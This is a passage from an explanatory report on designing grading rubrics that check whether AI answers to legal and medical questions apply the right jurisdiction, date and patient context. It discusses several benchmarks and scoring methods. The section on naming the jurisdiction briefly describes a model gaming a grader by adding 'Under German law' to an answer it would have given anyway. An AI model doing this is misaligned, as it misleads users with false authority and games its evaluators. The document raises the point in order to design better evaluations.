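| Original criterion | "Cites Rule 4 and gives a deadline" (+8) | "Suggests an over-the-counter painkiller" (+5) |
| Inapplicable answer that meets it | 30 days, the limit between private parties | Aspirin, which many adults can take |
| Context-bound criterion | "States that the deadline is 60 days because a federal agency is a party" (+8) | "Suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen at a child's dose" (+5) |
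| Negative criterion | "Tells the user that they have 30 days" (−8) | "Suggests aspirin for the child" (−8) |

Both negative criteria penalise advice, so an answer can explain that private parties have 30 days, or warn the parents against aspirin, without losing points.

Before writing the legal criterion, an expert has to work out which rule governs. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, describe the checks an AI system would need to make when assisting a judge. It would have to identify the country whose law applies and find the version in force when the events took place. It would also have to look for transitional provisions that delay or modify a new law, and check whether a special statute displaces the general one, for instance because one party is a consumer. A rubric author could use the same list, although Linna and Linna are not writing about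 grading.

Predicting which wrong rule an answer will use is harder than finding the right one. One easy method is to put the question to several models while drafting the rubric, then write a penalty for each wrong rule they give. This would probably reveal the 30-day default immediately, but it would miss mistakes that only later models make.

The main drawback is that each criterion applies to only one context. A rubric written for Berlin can't be used to grade the same question from Vienna, and an expert in German law may not be able to write the Austrian version.

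### Why naming the jurisdiction is not enough

A criterion that requires the answer to name the user's jurisdiction would be easier to check, because the grader doesn't need to know any law. Stanford Law School's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, a set of criteria for answers to people's legal questions, includes a similar item: "The response is specific to the user's jurisdiction." Stanford Law School classes this item as content coverage and says that a person or machine could judge such items without evaluating accuracy. It lists misrepresentations of law and of procedure as separate items under content quality.

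The separation matters for the Berlin family:

| Answer | Specific to the jurisdiction | No misrepresentation of law |
|---|---|---|
| "Under German law, only your child can cancel the contract" | Met | Not met |
| "The contract takes effect only if you approve it" | Doubtful, since it names no place | Met |
| "Under German law, the contract takes effect only if you approve it" | Met | Met |

If a developer rewarded only the first item, a model could earn the points by adding "Under German law" to the answer it would have written anyway. The wrong answer would then be worse, because the family would have less reason to doubt it.

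Scoring both items closes this gap in principle. But "No Misrepresentations of Law" is a generic criterion, so the grader has to know German law to apply it. Another item rewards an answer that asks for missing information about the user's location or situation, without specifying which missing fact would decide the case. The list is a sensible guide for a local legal-aid lawyer reviewing answers, but it is much less useful to an automatic grader.

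### Making other points depend on the rule

In an ordinary rubric, practical advice earns its points even when the rule behind it is wrong. Conditional scoring withholds some or all of them. Let *R* be the points for the legal rule after any penalty, *P* the points for practical advice, *M* the maximum score, and *m* a multiplier that depends on which rule the answer gives:

$$s = \frac{R + mP}{M}$$

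Ordinary scoring sets *m* to 1 for every answer. A strict version sets it to 0 unless the answer gives the governing rule and no conflicting one. A milder version sets it to ½ when the answer gives no definite rule. With the repaired Berlin rubric, all four answers below have *P* = 12 and *M* = 20:

| Rule given in the answer | *R* | Ordinary | Strict | Milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rule | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
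| Only that minors' contracts may not be binding | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Californian rule | −8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Both rules, as if both applied | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The strict version is harsh on the vague answer, which scores no better than the contradictory one even though it contains nothing false. Some points should also earn credit whether or not the condition is met. Contacting a consumer body is sensible under either law, and an instruction to call an ambulance should count even if the answer later gets a detail wrong.

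*GAPS*, the medical benchmark whose criteria come from guidelines, applies a similar condition to dangerous errors. An answer that contains a critical error, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, scores 0. An answer that recommended propranolol to a migraine patient with asthma would therefore score 0, even if its account of migraine were otherwise excellent. *GAPS* does not compare scores with and without this override, so the case for it relies on argument, without measurements of its effect.

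A condition also magnifies the grader's own mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects the rule criterion in 5% of correct German answers. Under ordinary scoring, each of those answers falls to 0.6, which lowers the average by 0.02. Under strict scoring, each falls to 0, and the average drops by 0.05. *GAPS* takes a majority vote of three models on each criterion. If each model were wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong in only

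$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007$$

of cases. Models that learn from similar text share many mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

Training is another reason to use the milder version. If a developer uses strict scoring and clips negative scores to 0, the vague answer and the Californian one receive the same reward, so training does not favor the vague answer, which is harmless.

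### Pairs that require a different answer

A single question can't show whether a model used the case context or would have given the same rule to anyone. A pair of questions can, if they differ in one respect that changes the correct answer:

| What changes | First version | Second version | Required change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | German law governs the membership | Californian law governs it | From the parents refusing approval to the minor cancelling |
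| Date | Did European guidance include sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer in early 2024? | Did it in late 2025? | From yes to no |
| One fact | The migraine patient has healthy lungs | The patient has asthma | From propranolol as an option to a warning against it |
| Irrelevant detail | The family lives in Berlin | The family lives in Munich | None |

The developer gives credit only if both answers in a pair are right. A model that ignores the context and always states the same rule would get half of the questions in the first three pairs right but pass none of those pairs. A model that picked one of two candidate rules at random would pass a quarter of them on average. The Munich pair tests for the opposite fault, changing the answer whenever any detail changes.

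CrossLex comes close to this design in law because it sets the same facts under three legal systems, but its questions are multiple choice. In medicine, *GAPS* alters its questions in several ways while keeping each rubric fixed. Adding plausible but irrelevant details to decision-making questions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 0.62 to 0.60. A false premise in the question lowered it to 0.33, though only 17 questions were of this type. The benchmark's program rejects any irrelevant addition that would introduce a new contraindication or threshold, so these additions test whether an answer stays the same when it should. A model that ignored the patient's details altogether could still look robust on this test.

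Each pair needs two rubrics, and a jurisdiction pair may need two experts. Pairs that change only one fact cost less because one doctor or lawyer can write both versions. Like other conditional answers, an answer that lists both outcomes should earn only partial credit when the question states the fact that decides between them.

### Sources and expiry dates

A criterion about a guideline or statute is easier to maintain if it carries a short record:

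- the jurisdiction it assumes
- the source, with its edition or date
- the date on which someone last checked it
- the date after which graders should stop using it until someone checks it again

When the bladder cancer criterion expires, the benchmark would suspend the criterion's seven points, and the maximum score would fall from 20 to 13. Scores from before and after the change would not be comparable, so the publisher would have to number the benchmark's versions. Expiry dates suit guidelines with a regular revision cycle better than they suit case law, because a court can recall a judgment on any day. For case law, a maintainer would also need alerts about new rulings.

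*GAPS* goes further by generating criteria from the source itself. Its first published set covers the most common type of lung cancer and starts from one US guideline:

1. A program collects the studies that the guideline cites, the studies those cite, and one more layer, then freezes the collection.
2. For each question, a software agent writes a search that specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome.
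3. The agent looks in guidelines first, then in reviews, trials and weaker evidence. If it finds too little, it widens the search but keeps any condition that is critical to safety.
4. The agent drafts an answer and extracts criteria from it, recording the source of each. Positive criteria are must-have, should-have or nice-to-have, and negative ones have a level of harm.

This process produced 1,691 criteria for 92 questions. The automatic verdicts matched the consensus of five senior clinicians 90% of the time (kappa 0.77). This agreement is good evidence that the grading was reliable, but it does not show that each criterion was right for the patient in the question.

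Specifying the patients in the search should help with applicability, and so should telling graders to accept a criterion only if the answer includes the right conditions and numbers. The weighting is less helpful because key qualifiers and adjustment rules are only should-haves, and the models often left them out. GPT-5 met more than 80% of the must-have criteria on the two easier kinds of question but substantially fewer of the should-have ones. A qualifier that decides whether the patient should receive the drug at all ought to be a must-have.

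The frozen collection is based on the third 2025 version of the guideline, so someone has to rerun the program for each new version and start from a different guideline for patients outside the United States. *GAPS* also acknowledges that people still need to check the generated criteria.

### Localisation by model draft and medical review

Adapting a good rubric written for another country may take less work than writing a new one. *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese version of 79 HealthBench conversations, documents how much of the adaptation a model can do.

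GPT-5.5 first translated the criteria. It then searched the web for Japanese sources and proposed a localised version of each criterion, with citations and a reason for any change. A specialist doctor compared the original, the translation and the proposal, and chose what to keep. Of the 1,030 criteria, the specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7%, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other doctors then reviewed the criteria without knowing who or what had written each one, and both approved 93.6%. At least one reviewer objected to 14.1% of the plain translations, compared with 5.0% of the model's proposals.

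The doctors still found five criteria with foreign assumptions that both the model and the first specialist had missed. In each, a Japanese term made the criterion look local. Some named a Japanese institution that did not offer the service in question, or kept the foreign institution beside the Japanese one. Another kind kept a foreign drug classification. These criteria resemble the answer that begins "Under German law" and then gives Californian law, but here the fault is in the rubric. The reviewers may also have missed others.

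Adapting a grading criterion for another country can take more than changing product names, as a cough syrup case originally in Italian shows. One criterion penalised a claim about the ingredients of an Italian product. The corresponding Japanese product has different ingredients, so changing only the name would have penalised a true statement. The localised version changes the criterion's logic but keeps its purpose.

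*JHealthBench-L* concludes that models are good at replacing local details, while doctors are needed to delete, split and reweight criteria. That division came partly from the prompt, which barred the model from changing the points or adding, deleting, merging or splitting criteria. Without those limits, the model might have done some of the doctors' work or made more mistakes.

The researchers budgeted an hour of doctors' time per conversation, 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each of two reviewers. They paid about 860,000 yen for 80 conversations. At the same rate, all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would take 5,000 hours and cost about 54 million yen to cover one country and one edition of its guidelines.

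### Checking claims against retrieved evidence

The remedies so far depend on someone knowing the right rule when the rubric is written. A program can instead look up each claim after the model has answered. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 pairs of HealthBench answers. The two answers in each pair had the same rubric score, although one contained an inserted error. Their program split an answer into claims, turned each claim into a search query, and judged whether the results supported the claim.

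The program extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases. Overall, it caught

$$0.887 \times 0.875 \approx 0.78$$

of errors that the rubrics had missed. It did best on errors that are hard to anticipate in a rubric, such as invented studies, wrong doses and additional diagnoses.

But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked these answers for mistakes, so some of the flags may be right. If flags on the rest of the text were independent of the flag on the inserted error, rejecting every answer with a flagged claim would remove about 90% of the altered answers and 55% of the originals. The flags are useful for deciding what a doctor should read, but too indiscriminate for scoring. Searching a curated medical collection might produce fewer false alarms than a general search. Farrow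 and colleagues name a tool that does this but did not test it because of the cost.

The query would have to include the case context to detect an inapplicable answer. A search for "a minor can cancel a contract" will find support in Californian sources, but those sources should not support a query about whether a minor in Germany can cancel a paid membership in 2026. The study did not test such queries, and adding context could introduce errors because the program has to work out which facts matter.

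Farrow and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding a criterion for each kind of error in their list. On a subset of HealthBench, a grader using these criteria caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of excessive urgency and 61.8% of wrong treatments. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the criteria for the same kinds of error they had inserted. The grader also sometimes marked real studies as fabricated.

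A developer could add the criterion "Applies the law of another jurisdiction" to every legal rubric in the same way. The expert would not have to list every foreign rule, but the grader would still need to recognise which country a rule came from. The study did not test such a criterion.

### Separate scores for correctness and coverage

An answer that states a wrong rule can still get a high overall score if it also contains a lot of good advice. DeCE, the method in *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), gives two scores instead of one. It starts from an expert's reference answer, which separates required information from authorities that are merely helpful. A model turns the required information into criteria, and *recall* is the share of these criteria that the graded answer meets. The model also splits the graded answer into points, and *precision* is the share of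 these points that the reference answer supports.

In an example about medical malpractice in Minnesota, an answer meets three of four criteria, and the reference supports four of its six points. Its recall is 0.75 and its precision 0.67. For comparisons, Yu and colleagues combine the two in a measure that favours recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R} = \frac{5 \times 0.67 \times 0.75}{4 \times 0.67 + 0.75} \approx 0.73$$

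where *P* is precision and *R* is now recall.

Measuring precision can catch an inapplicable rule that nobody predicted. If a German reference answer does not support the claim that the minor can cancel, the claim lowers precision even if the rubric has no negative criterion for it. The combined score would barely fall, though. If an answer makes five supported points, meets every criterion, and then adds the Californian rule, its precision is 5/6, or 0.83, but its F₂ is still 0.96. A developer concerned with applicability would need to look at precision separately and check which point failed.

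Yu and colleagues tested DeCE on 224 questions about US law. On 100 answers that legal experts had also marked, DeCE's F₂ scores correlated with the experts' at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a model that gave each answer one overall mark. The comparison favours DeCE because the experts, like DeCE, marked precision and recall. Only one expert marked each answer, and the experts agreed with DeCE less on precision (0.69) than on recall (0.80).

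Experts left most of the 979 criteria unchanged. They revised 11.95%, discarded 0.7% and added another 2.0%. Some revisions made vague wording more specific, while others allowed alternative precedents. The method still needs a correct reference answer for the right context, and producing one takes the most effort. Yu and colleagues estimate that writing or evaluating one example takes up to an hour.

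### Asking lawyers which answer is better

Experts can also grade without criteria by choosing the better of two answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford, Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, compared this method with rubric scoring on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in analysis, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. Practising lawyers then either scored the answers with an expert's rubric or compared them in pairs.

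The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order, with 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the reverse. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubric scores averaged 0.150. A comparison also took a median of 1.92 minutes, versus 4.74 for a rubric. Comparisons had the same advantage when GPT-5.4 replaced the lawyers.

The gap is striking, but these answers may have been unusually easy to compare. All six qualities rose or fell together, and readers may recognise the style of an answer written to be "excellent" without checking the law. An inapplicable answer, by contrast, is often fluent and thorough but has one decisive fault. *JudgmentBench* did not test such answers, and its tasks and lawyers were American.

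A preference also depends on who gives it. A German lawyer would probably reject the Californian answer for the Berlin family, while a lawyer from Los Angeles might prefer it. And a preference does not record the reason, so a developer can't tell whether an answer lost because it applied the wrong law or because its opening was dull. *JudgmentBench* suggests using rubrics to guide comparisons. To test applicability, the rubric could state just the governing rule and the fact that triggers it.

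### What narrow criteria miss and reject

An expert writing context-bound criteria can't list every mistake, so a narrow rubric will miss the ones that nobody foresaw. It may also reject a good answer that reaches the right result in another way. Farrow and colleagues describe the first problem as a trade-off between coverage and specificity. They say broad criteria can cover matters that are hard to specify, such as whether a treatment is appropriate, but depend more on the grader's knowledge.

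The missed errors are a reason to add other checks rather than return to broad criteria alone. A rubric can keep the broad criterion "The answer is legally accurate" to cover any errors the grader notices, and use context-bound criteria for the few points that decide the case. An expert can then use precision scores and retrieved evidence to find claims that no criterion covers.

Narrow criteria can cause graders to reject valid alternatives, as with the six chest-pain answers that lost nine points for omitting the number 119. The drafting prompt for *JHealthBench-L* made this more likely. It used this case as an example, with an instruction not to broaden "calls 119" to include going to an emergency department or consulting a provider. The instruction protects a criterion's original purpose, but it also excludes some reasonable answers.

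Law has more of these cases, because lawyers can often support the same conclusion with different authorities. DeCE counts a valid precedent as unsupported if the reference answer omits it. This may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median recall close to 1 but a median precision of only about 0.42. In the Berlin case, an answer might get the family out of the contract through the cancellation rights any customer has, but it would still miss the eight points for parental approval.

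Rewording the criteria can prevent some of this. A criterion should require a particular authority only when the case depends on it, and otherwise require the result and the fact that leads to it. For Berlin, the criterion could accept "refusing approval or another route that German law gives this family", though the grader would then need to know the other routes. For such cases, Yu and colleagues propose that graders accept an equivalent precedent if it is valid for the jurisdiction and date, and that a lawyer review authorities the method often rejects and add the sound ones to the reference answer. The first few answers that cited the customer's cancellation right would still lose points, until a German lawyer reviewed one of them.
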